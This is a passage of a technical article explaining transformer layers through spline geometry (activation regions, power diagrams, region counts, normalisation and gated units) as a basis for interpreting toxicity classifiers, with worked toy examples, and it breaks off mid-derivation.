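# Geometric and spline descriptions of transformer layers and their use in explaining text classifiers

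## Transformer layers, regions and text classifiers: the background

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. It represents each word or word fragment of a text (a token) as a long list of numbers (a vector) and updates these vectors in a stack of layers that all have the same design. Each vector can be treated as a point in space, so a layer can be described geometrically. A layer's feedforward block, if it contains simple on/off switches, divides its input space into regions and applies one fixed multiply-and-add formula in each. The output of an attention block always lies inside a shape whose corners are computed from the tokens it reads.

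This matters for text classifiers because a transformer that flags a comment as abusive returns a score but no reason. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) derived a few hundred numbers per text from the geometry and used them to detect toxic language. They worked with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, open models from 2023 that newer ones have long surpassed. The design of the layer has changed much less. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka finds that current open models are structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019, with refinements in a few components.

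### One sentence through one layer

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might split the sentence "Nobody likes you" into one token per word. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token, so three vectors enter the first layer. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, each vector is several thousand numbers long. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral.

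The layer begins by normalising each vector, which means rescaling it to a standard length. Llama's version, RMSNorm, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\lVert h\rVert$ the length of the vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13), so the direction survives and the length does not. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that have dropped the subtraction.

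Attention comes next, and it is the only place in the layer where information passes between tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel, and each multiplies every normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "you", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of "Nobody", "likes" and "you" itself, and divides each result by a constant. It then applies softmax, a function that turns the three results into positive numbers that sum to 1, called attention weights. A causal mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so "Nobody", at the start of the sentence, receives information only from itself.

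Suppose the weights for "you" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and suppose the values have just two coordinates: (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). The head's output is then

$$0.5\,(4,0) + 0.2\,(0,4) + 0.3\,(0,0) = (2,\ 0.8).$$

Another matrix brings each head's output back to the full length, and the block sums the results over the heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum. In the usual description, the model joins the head outputs end to end and then applies one large matrix. The two calculations are equivalent, but the sum is easier to draw.

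The model then adds the attention output to the vector that entered the block. This is the residual addition, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes its purpose plainly: information accumulates across layers because each block adds to the representation and does not replace it. A second normalisation, the feedforward block and another addition complete the layer. If $H$ stands for the three vectors together,

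$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H)), \qquad H'' = H' + \mathrm{Feedforward}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H')).$$

The feedforward block treats each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, adds a fixed vector (the bias), applies a switch to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are called units, and there are typically three or four times as many units as coordinates in the vector. One such switch, $\max(0, a)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Llama and related models use a more elaborate gated unit, SwiGLU, which multiplies a smoothly switched signal by a second linear signal, making the geometry harder to state exactly.

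Balestriero and colleagues write the layer more compactly, with a single normalisation, and their last addition uses $H$ where Llama uses $H'$. Their equations therefore don't exactly match running code.

After the last layer, a language model converts the final vectors into scores for the next token. To classify text instead, one can train the network to output a toxicity score directly, or leave the language model unchanged and pass some numbers from its layers to a small separate classifier. Balestriero and colleagues did the latter.

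### Pieces, regions and hulls

An affine map is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector. With one input and one output, it is $y = ax + b$, whose graph is a straight line. The function $\max(0, x)$, known as the rectifier or ReLU, equals $0$ when $x$ is negative and $x$ otherwise, so it is affine on each side of zero but not overall. A function like this, which applies a different affine map in each region of its input space, is called a piecewise affine map, or affine spline.

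Two such units already give something more interesting. Consider

$$g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 0$ | off | off | $0$ |
| $0 < x < \tfrac{1}{2}$ | on | off | $2x$ |
| $x > \tfrac{1}{2}$ | on | on | $2 - 2x$ |

The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Each row of the table is a region, a set of inputs on which the same units are on, so that one affine map applies throughout. Each region is named by its activation pattern, the list of which units are on and which are off. Two units allow four patterns, but no region has the pattern off/on because $x$ would have to be both below 0 and above $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

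With two inputs, a unit's boundary is a line across a plane; with thousands of inputs it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the ceiling on how many regions $n$ units in one layer can produce from $d$ inputs:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}.$$

Three lines divide a plane into at most $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ regions, one fewer than the eight on/off patterns. At the width of a language model, the maximum number of regions is enormous. Balestriero and colleagues observe that each token of a text will almost surely fall in a region of its own. A token's region is therefore of little use for classifying texts, because hardly any two tokens share one. Classification has to use a coarser feature instead, such as the share of units that are on or the distance to the nearest boundary.

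The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For three points, it is the triangle between them. In the attention example, the output (2, 0.8) is a weighted average of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), so it lies in their triangle, and no other choice of attention weights could move it outside. The triangle would still be two-dimensional if its corners had thousands of coordinates each, because two numbers are enough to locate a point within it. A set's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A coiled wire in a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, although locating a point on it relative to the walls takes three numbers.

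### Scoring a toxicity detector

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns one or more scores, commonly between 0 and 1, that should be higher for insults, threats, hate and similar content. The Jigsaw dataset, a standard test, consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labeled for six attributes: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment can have more than one of these labels, so a classifier for Jigsaw gives each comment six scores.

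The detector's operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers usually report the ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged as the cut-off varies. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

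ROC-AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one toxic and one harmless comment, in which the detector gives the toxic comment the higher score. A tie counts as half. Suppose a detector gives two toxic comments the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is about 83%. Halving every score would change nothing, since only the order matters. On Jigsaw, the official figure is the average of six ROC-AUCs, one per attribute.

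A toxicity detector can have a high ROC-AUC even when most of the comments it flags are harmless, because ROC-AUC does not account for how rare toxic comments are. For example, if 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, a cut-off that catches 90% of the toxic ones and flags 5% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. About 85% of the flagged comments are then harmless, yet the detector can easily have a ROC-AUC above 90%.

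### Three things called an explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least three different achievements here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding kind of explanation is prediction, in which a simple model predicts the classifier's output from a few readable quantities. The model can succeed even if the classifier doesn't use those quantities. If the toxic comments in a dataset happen to be short, a word count will predict a good detector's scores fairly well, even if nothing inside the detector measures length. In the geometric work, Balestriero and colleagues trained their small classifiers to match human labels, which produces a new detector rather than an explanation of an existing one. To explain an existing detector in the predictive sense, one would have to fit its outputs.

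Attribution divides the credit for a single decision among the parts of the input. Ferrando and colleagues describe two main families of method. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with small changes to each token's vector. Perturbation methods delete or alter a token and record the difference in the output. If a detector gave "Nobody likes you" a score of 0.7 and "likes you" a score of 0.1, deletion would credit "Nobody" with 0.6. Deletion can miss redundant evidence, however. If a comment contains two insults, removing either one may leave the score almost unchanged, and each would then appear to have had no influence.

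To find an internal cause, one has to alter something inside the network, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the output changes as expected. Even a very strong correlation inside a network can mislead. In many language models, a few tokens carry extreme values in a few coordinates, and certain tokens attract large attention weights whatever they mean. These two patterns usually occur together, often on the same tokens, but Sun and colleagues could suppress the extreme values and keep the attention pattern by changing how the model normalises its vectors. Changing a model's design is a heavier intervention than switching off a unit in a finished classifier, but the same reasoning applies. A geometric feature that tracks toxicity perfectly might still play no part in producing the score.

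### Where the idea came from

The region picture began as an argument about why deep networks do better than shallow ones. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, counted the regions of ReLU networks. About two months later, in 2014, Montúfar and colleagues improved the count using an idea they call folding. For example, the tent function maps the two halves of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the same outputs, as if folding a strip of paper, so anything the next layer does happens in both halves. Chaining ten tents gives 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1 from 20 units, whereas 20 units in a single layer give at most 21. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, still presents the 2014 bound as the main evidence that depth helps more than width. However, the bound applies to what well-chosen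 weights can achieve, and a trained network may have far fewer regions.

*A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) shifted attention from the number of regions to what happens inside one. It showed that a large class of networks are compositions of spline operators, so for any given input the whole network reduces to a single affine map. It also proposed measuring the similarity of two inputs by comparing the regions they fall in. In interpretability research, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) built on this work in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which tried regions as a unit of meaning in image classifiers and language models, including GPT-2. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, in a paper first circulated in 2023, added a description of the attention block and a set of features for whole texts.

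Anyone explaining a text classifier this way has to work in a certain order. They first describe the two blocks, noting where smooth or gated units make the description approximate. They then measure how many dimensions real texts occupy, because the hull only limits where an attention output can be. From the description and the measurements, they can compute features of a text and test a detector that uses them, preferably on unfamiliar data and against simple baselines such as a word count. It is best to explain the detector's individual decisions only after that test, because one can derive local formulas just as easily from a detector that has learned an accidental pattern in its dataset as from a sound one.

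## Writing a feedforward layer as a piecewise affine map

A feedforward block with ReLU switches computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = V\max(0,\ W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}) + \mathbf{e},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of one token, $W$ and $V$ are the block's two matrices, and $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ are its biases. Each row of $W$ belongs to one unit. The switch is the only nonlinear step, and for any given token each switch is either on or off. Four steps therefore reduce the block to the one affine map that applies at that token.

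1. Compute the pre-activations $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}$, the numbers that enter the switches.
2. Record their signs. Units with a positive pre-activation are on, and the rest are off.
3. Delete the rows of $W$ and $\mathbf{c}$ that belong to units that are off, and the matching columns of $V$.
4. Multiply what remains into one matrix and one offset. If $S$ is the set of units that are on, then $A = V_S W_S$ and $\mathbf{b} = V_S\mathbf{c}_S + \mathbf{e}$.

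For ReLU, $f(\mathbf{x}) = A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$ is exact and holds for every input in the same region. The gated units in Llama-type models need separate treatment.

In code, one can multiply by a diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, as Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020) do in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*. This has the same effect as deleting the units that are off, but keeps the matrices the same shape. Their shortcut is to compute $A$ as the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which any deep-learning library can do, and then subtract to get the offset, $\mathbf{b} = f(\mathbf{x}) - A\mathbf{x}$.

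The deletion step also limits the rank of $A$, which can't exceed the number of units that are on. If only 50 units are on, the block's outputs over the region lie in an affine subspace of at most 50 dimensions, even when each output vector has thousands of coordinates.

### A toy layer in full

Take a layer with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two units. The rows of $W$ are (1, −1) and (1, 1), the biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and 2, with no output bias:

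$$f(x, y) = \max(0,\ x - y) + 2\max(0,\ x + y - 1).$$

At the point (2, 1) the pre-activations are $2 - 1 = 1$ and $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$. Both units are on, so both rows stay. The matrix is $1\cdot(1,-1) + 2\cdot(1,1) = (3, 1)$ and the offset is $1\cdot 0 + 2\cdot(-1) = -2$. The local map is $3x + y - 2$, which gives 5 at (2, 1). Calculating the output directly from the pre-activations also gives $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$.

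Unit 1 changes state at the line $x = y$, and unit 2 at the line $x + y = 1$. The lines cross at right angles at (½, ½) and divide the plane into four regions. In each region, the drawing shows the state of unit 1, then of unit 2, with the local affine map underneath.

```
      x + y = 1                    x = y
            \       off / on        /
              \    2x + 2y - 2    /
                \               /
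                  \           /
                    \       /
                      \   /
      off / off         X        on / on
          0           /   \     3x + y - 2
                    /       \
                  /           \
                /               \
              /     on / off      \
            /         x - y         \
```

The distance from a point to a unit's boundary is the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of the unit's row:

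$$\mathrm{dist}_k(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_k|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert}.$$

Both rows here have length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. One point from each region gives:

| Point | Pre-activations | Region | Output | Distance to $x = y$ | Distance to $x + y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2 | on/on | 5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, −1) | 1, −2 | on/off | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
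| (0, 2) | −2, 1 | off/on | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0) | −1, −2 | off/off | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The smallest of these distances is how far an input can move in any direction before its formula stops applying. Moving from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6) crosses the line $x = y$ and turns unit 1 off. The old formula would give 3.8 there, but the layer outputs 4. The error is small because the function is continuous, so the two formulas agree on the boundary. Their difference, $(3x + y - 2) - (2x + 2y - 2) = x - y$, is the contribution of the unit that switched. The same is true in a layer of any width, so neighbouring regions usually have similar maps.

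### Each unit as a maximum

A ReLU unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, its pre-activation and the constant zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, an expanded version of their spline-theory paper from the same year, build the whole description on this observation. They define a max-affine spline as a function of the form

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{r=1,\dots,R}\ (\boldsymbol{\alpha}_r\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta_r).$$

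ReLU has $R = 2$, with slopes $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{0}$. The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, has slopes $\mathbf{w}$ and a small multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. The absolute value has slopes $\mathbf{w}$ and $-\mathbf{w}$. Max-pooling returns the largest of a group of numbers, so it already has this form. A layer of $K$ units is a list of $K$ such maxima, which Balestriero and Baraniuk call a max-affine spline operator.

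A max-affine spline is useful because its slopes and offsets determine its regions, since each piece applies wherever it is the largest. Every training step that changes a unit's weights therefore also moves its boundary. With an ordinary spline, one has to choose both the pieces and the places where they join, and optimising the two together is hard.

A maximum of affine functions is always convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The converse holds too: one can write any continuous, convex, piecewise affine function as a maximum. Since both output weights in the toy layer are positive, its output is convex and equals

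$$\max(0,\ x - y,\ 2x + 2y - 2,\ 3x + y - 2).$$

At (2, 1) the four candidates are 0, 1, 4 and 5. The tent function from the background section cannot be written this way because its second output weight is negative, which makes it bend down at its peak. Output matrices in real models also contain negative numbers, so the spline literature ends a layer at the switch and counts the matrix $V$ as part of the next one. A transformer's whole feedforward block is generally not a max-affine spline operator, but its switched units are, and they alone determine the regions.

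### Why the regions form a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram assigns every point of a map to its nearest centre, as when each house belongs to the closest post office. A power diagram gives some centres a head start. It assigns a point $\mathbf{x}$ to the centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for which

$$\lVert\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 - \rho$$

is smallest, where each centre has its own number $\rho$. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that every layer of max-affine units divides its input space in this way.

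The proof idea fits in a few lines. Each unit outputs the larger of its two pieces, whatever the other units do. So among all conceivable on/off patterns, the one that actually occurs at $\mathbf{x}$ is the one with the largest sum of pieces. For any pattern, let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the sum of the slopes of its pieces and $\beta$ the sum of their offsets. The pattern at $\mathbf{x}$ maximises $\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$. Now expand the square:

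$$\lVert\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 - (\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + 2\beta) = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 - 2(\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta).$$

The term $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$ is the same for every pattern, so maximising the sum is equivalent to minimising the left-hand side. This is the rule of a power diagram with $\rho = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + 2\beta$. The paper calls $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the centroid of the region and $\rho$ its radius, although $\rho$ behaves more like a squared radius. Its formulas for deep networks define the radius with the opposite sign and add it instead of subtracting it, which matters when implementing them.

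For the toy layer at the point (2, 1), the calculation gives:

| Pattern | Centroid | Radius | Squared distance from (2, 1) | Distance minus radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off/off | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| on/off | (1, −1) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| off/on | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on/on | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The centroids (1, 1) and (2, 0) are equally close to the point, and only the radius puts it in the on/on region. A centroid need not be in the middle of its region, and *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it can lie outside the region altogether because of the radius. In the toy layer, the centroids (0, 0) and (1, 1) sit on the line $x = y$, at the edges of their regions. Raising the first bias from 0 to 0.5 puts the origin inside the on/off region, although it is still the centroid of off/off.

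The diagram adds no information to the signs, since its centroids and radii come from the same weights and biases. A layer with 10,000 units has $2^{10{,}000}$ candidate centroids, far too many to compare distances to, whereas 10,000 sign checks are enough to find the region. The diagram does supply one representative vector per region. This vector is the sum of the hidden units' gradients, so a single backward pass can compute it. In the on/on region the sum is (2, 0), while the gradient of the output is (3, 1) because it includes the output weights.

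The centroid formula also implies that regions can't vary independently, because changing one unit's row shifts the centroid of every region in which that unit is on. Balestriero and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to modify one region of a layer without affecting the others. Fine-tuning a model to repair its behaviour on one kind of text will therefore change the maps it applies to other kinds.

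### How later layers subdivide the regions

Suppose a detector flags an input whenever the toy layer's output exceeds 2. That decision is one more unit, in a second layer, with pre-activation $f(x, y) - 2$. Within each first-layer region $f$ is affine, so the new unit's boundary is a straight line there, but it is a different line in each region:

| First-layer region | Boundary of the new unit |
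|---|---|
| on/on | $3x + y = 4$ |
| on/off | $x - y = 2$ |
| off/on | $x + y = 2$ |
| off/off | none, since $0 = 2$ has no solution |

The pieces join at (1, 1) and (1.5, −0.5), where the line bends. The line cuts three of the four regions in two and misses the fourth, making seven regions in total. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a boundary a bent hyperplane and show that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Each old region gets its own power diagram. A third layer divides the new regions again, and the regions stay convex however many layers there are.

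Hanin and Rolnick distinguish these activation regions from linear regions, on each of which the network computes a single affine function. If the second-layer unit is a ReLU and the only output, the network outputs zero on all four regions where that unit is off. Those four merge into one linear region, so the seven activation regions make only four linear regions. Outside such cases, the network almost always computes different affine functions on neighbouring activation regions, so the two counts are usually close.

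*The Geometry of Deep Networks* defines the angle at which a decision boundary bends as the angle between the local gradients on either side. In the toy layer, this angle is about 27 degrees for the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2), and about 63 degrees for (3, 1) and (1, −1). Rescaling all the weights by the same factor changes neither angle, so a classifier's overall steepness is a poor guide to how sharply its decision boundary turns.

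The four-step procedure extends to a stack of layers. Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Autoencoders*, write the matrix for one region of a network with $L$ layers as

$$A = W_L\,Q_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots Q_1W_1,$$

where each $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones for that layer's switches. Each layer's bias goes through the later matrices of the same product, and the results add up to the offset.

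In a transformer, though, attention sits between the feedforward layers. Its softmax is not piecewise affine, so the bent-hyperplane description does not apply to the whole model. The safest approach is to describe each feedforward block separately, with straight boundaries in the space of its input vectors.

### Biases, normalisation and residual connections

Black and colleagues explain that a unit's weights set the orientation of its boundary and its bias sets the boundary's height. Llama-type feedforward blocks have no biases, so every boundary goes through the origin. Scaling an input by a positive number then scales every pre-activation by the same number, so no sign changes. A region that contains a point therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through that point, which makes the region a cone. With both biases at zero, the toy layer still has four regions and (2, 1) is still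 in the on/on region, but the lines cross at (0, 0) and the local map is $3x + y$.

This matters because a normalisation step precedes the block. Plain RMSNorm multiplies a vector by a positive number, which moves the token along a ray from the origin and leaves the activation pattern unchanged. In the toxicity study, Balestriero and colleagues use this fact to argue that a token's region can be identified while ignoring normalisation. However, their proof doesn't cover learned gains or mean subtraction, and it requires the biases to be zero.

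Take the biases first. In the original toy layer, with biases 0 and −1, the point (0.4, 0.3) has pre-activations 0.1 and −0.3 and lies in on/off. RMSNorm moves it to about (1.13, 0.85), where both units are on. In general, a unit with bias $c$ that follows RMSNorm switches on when the angle $\theta$ between the token's vector and the unit's row satisfies

$$\cos\theta > -\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

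where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With $c = 0$ the boundary is a flat hyperplane, at 90 degrees to the row. With any other bias it is a curved cone in the space of the unnormalised vectors, so the regions there no longer have flat sides.

In real models, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Gains of 1 and 3 would turn (2, 1) into (2, 3), so unit 1, which depends on $x - y$, would switch off. Multiplying each column of $W$ by the corresponding gain before computing regions accounts for this. If no gain is zero, this stretches the cones without changing their number, but a token may well fall in a different one.

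LayerNorm's mean subtraction has a similar effect. For example, a unit with weight row (1, 0, 0) and no bias is on at (1, 2, 3), but subtracting the mean changes the input to (−1, 0, 1) and turns the unit off. One can correct for this by multiplying any gains into $W$ and then subtracting each row's mean from that row, which gives the same pre-activations as subtracting the mean from the input. LayerNorm often also adds a learned shift, which acts like a bias and makes the boundaries curved again.

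These corrections are needed only when starting from the vector before normalisation. The code that Balestriero and colleagues published runs inside the feedforward block, after the whole normalisation step, so the signs it computes are the ones the model uses.

Even when rescaling keeps a point in the same region, it can change the point's distance to the region's boundary. With zero biases, the point (2, 1) is 0.71 from the line $x = y$ before RMSNorm and 0.45 after it, because the distance shrinks in proportion to the vector. The block is also not affine in the unnormalised vector, since within a region it computes $A\sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{x}/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$, which depends only on the direction of $\mathbf{x}$. Distances and local maps should therefore refer to the normalised vector.

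A layer has two residual additions, which have different effects. The one after the feedforward block adds the block's input to its output. The switches have already acted by then, so this addition can't change their pattern. For a single unit, $\max(0, x) + x = \max(x, 2x)$, which still switches at zero. Without normalisation in between, the local matrix changes from $A$ to $A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

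The addition before the block instead combines the token's vector with the output of attention, which moves the token but leaves every boundary in place. If attention adds (−2, 1) to a token at (2, 1), the token moves to (0, 2), and its pattern in the toy layer changes from on/on to off/on. The surrounding words can therefore change which affine map applies to a word.

### How many regions there are

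A layer with $m$ units and $d$ inputs has exactly $\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{m}{k}$ regions, the upper bound from the background section, when its hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly chosen weights and biases satisfy this condition almost surely.

One can derive the formula by adding hyperplanes one at a time. Nine lines in general position cut the plane into 46 regions. A tenth line crosses all nine, which cut it into 10 segments, and each segment splits one region in two, so the total rises to 56. Without biases the hyperplanes all meet at the origin, and the corresponding count is only $2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$. For ten units:

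| Input dimension | General position | All through the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 56 | 20 |
| 3 | 176 | 92 |

Ten units have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, but most of them never occur when the input has only a few dimensions. With ten or more dimensions, all 1,024 do. Balestriero and colleagues use the same growth to link the two halves of a transformer layer. The number of feedforward regions that the attention output can reach rises exponentially with the number of dimensions it occupies. They describe this as an upper bound, so it limits how many regions tokens could fall in but doesn't count the regions that tokens from real text do fall in.

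Deep networks have far fewer regions than they could. In a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 ReLU units, each layer can cut each existing region into at most 529 pieces, which allows up to $529^3$, or about 148 million, regions. Hanin and Rolnick predicted about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$, roughly what a single layer of 96 units would give, and networks with random initial weights matched the prediction.

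Regions can be counted by adding the units one at a time and checking which existing regions each new boundary cuts. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, regions were counted along planes through the origin and two training images. The number dipped slightly early in training, recovered, and never grew exponentially. When networks were trained to memorise random labels for random points, a task that ought to benefit from extra regions, the count rose only to a small multiple of its starting value.

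They explain that a unit in a deep layer creates many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero repeatedly as the input moves. That requires either very large gradients or closely coordinated gradients and biases, and ordinary training rarely produces either. Their theorem covers the average over random weights, under conditions on the gradients and biases, and the evidence for trained networks comes from small experiments. They expected similar results for residual networks but had not checked the details.

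This doesn't lower the count for a single transformer block, because the surprising result is about deep networks and a feedforward block has only one layer of ReLU units. With biases and hyperplanes in general position, a ReLU block with 4,096 input coordinates and 16,384 units has about $2^{13{,}300}$ regions. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* reports that even in much smaller image classifiers, no two images shared a region of the full network at any point in training. The density of region boundaries around real inputs is therefore more informative than the total number of regions.

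Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured that density in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They placed a small frame of points around an input, passed the frame through the network, and counted the units whose boundaries separated any of its points. The count tends to fall late in training, as the boundaries move away from the data. They attribute this to massive activations, the extreme coordinate values described in the background section. By the distance formula, an extreme coordinate can put a point far from a boundary. In the toy layer, moving (2, 1) to (20, 1) raises its distance to the line $x = y$ from 0.71 to 13.4.

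To test the idea, they set the largest activations to zero and, for comparison, the same number of random ones.

| Model | Boundaries near an input | Largest activations zeroed | Random activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 11.65 | 43.09 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

The intervention supports a causal link, but it also badly damaged the models. The small GPT's accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, and that of Pythia 160M, an open language model, fell from 41% to 21%. Some of the extra boundaries might simply reflect a network that no longer works properly. The accompanying proofs also assume ReLU switches. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using distance to a boundary as a feature of a text, because a few extreme coordinates can strongly influence that distance and may have little to do with the text's meaning.

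## Gated and smooth activations: where the description stops being exact

Few current language models use ReLU blocks. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2026) describes SwiGLU as the default feedforward block, and *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models use a close relative, GEGLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). Both blocks multiply the output of a smooth switch by another linear function of the token. The smooth switch alone would leave the piecewise affine description approximately correct, but the multiplication makes it less accurate.

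### The product of two branches

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed SwiGLU and several variants of it. Without biases, which Shazeer left out, they all have the form

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = V\,\bigl[\phi(W\mathbf{x}) \odot P\mathbf{x}\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is the switch and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. There are three matrices instead of two. In the code of Llama-type models, $W$ is the gate projection, $P$ the up projection and $V$ the down projection. Each unit owns one row $\mathbf{w}$ of $W$ and one row $\mathbf{p}$ of $P$, so it computes two numbers, a gate $g = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and a value $u = \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Its output is

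$$\text{ReGLU:}\ \max(0, g)\,u, \qquad\qquad \text{SwiGLU:}\ g\,\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at $g = 0$. The function $g\,\sigma(g)$ on its own goes by the name SiLU, or Swish.

Take a unit with gate $x - y$ and value $x + y$:

| Point | Gate | Value | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10.57 |
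| (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 0 | −0.81 |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | −3 | −3 | −2.19 |

Where the gate is positive, the ReGLU unit computes $(x - y)(x + y) = x^2 - y^2$, whose graph is a curved surface. Doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) quadruples the output, whereas a ReLU unit without a bias would only double its output.

The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of units from 3,072 to 2,048 to compensate. The gated blocks still predicted missing text better. The ReLU version finished training with a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.677, against 1.645 for ReGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. A bilinear block, which multiplies the two branches without an activation function, reached 1.648. In repeated shorter runs the standard deviation was at most 0.01, so the gap to ReLU is probably real, although this was one fairly small model. A bilinear block applies one quadratic formula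 everywhere, so it has no regions. Most of the gain over ReLU therefore seems to come from the product, which the spline description leaves out.

Shazeer did not explain why gating helps. Lyu and colleagues have since argued, from theory and experiments on small networks, that it mainly speeds up training.

### Reading a smooth switch as a soft region

Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the activation in Llama-type models is smooth, but still call the piecewise affine formula an exact description of the feedforward block, arguing that a smooth unit is a ReLU with probabilistic region membership. The underlying result comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), *From Hard to Soft*.

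A ReLU unit with pre-activation $a$ has two affine pieces, $a$ and 0, and outputs the larger. Suppose it averages them instead, with weights from a softmax over the two pieces. The weight of the "on" piece is

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{0}} = \sigma(a),$$

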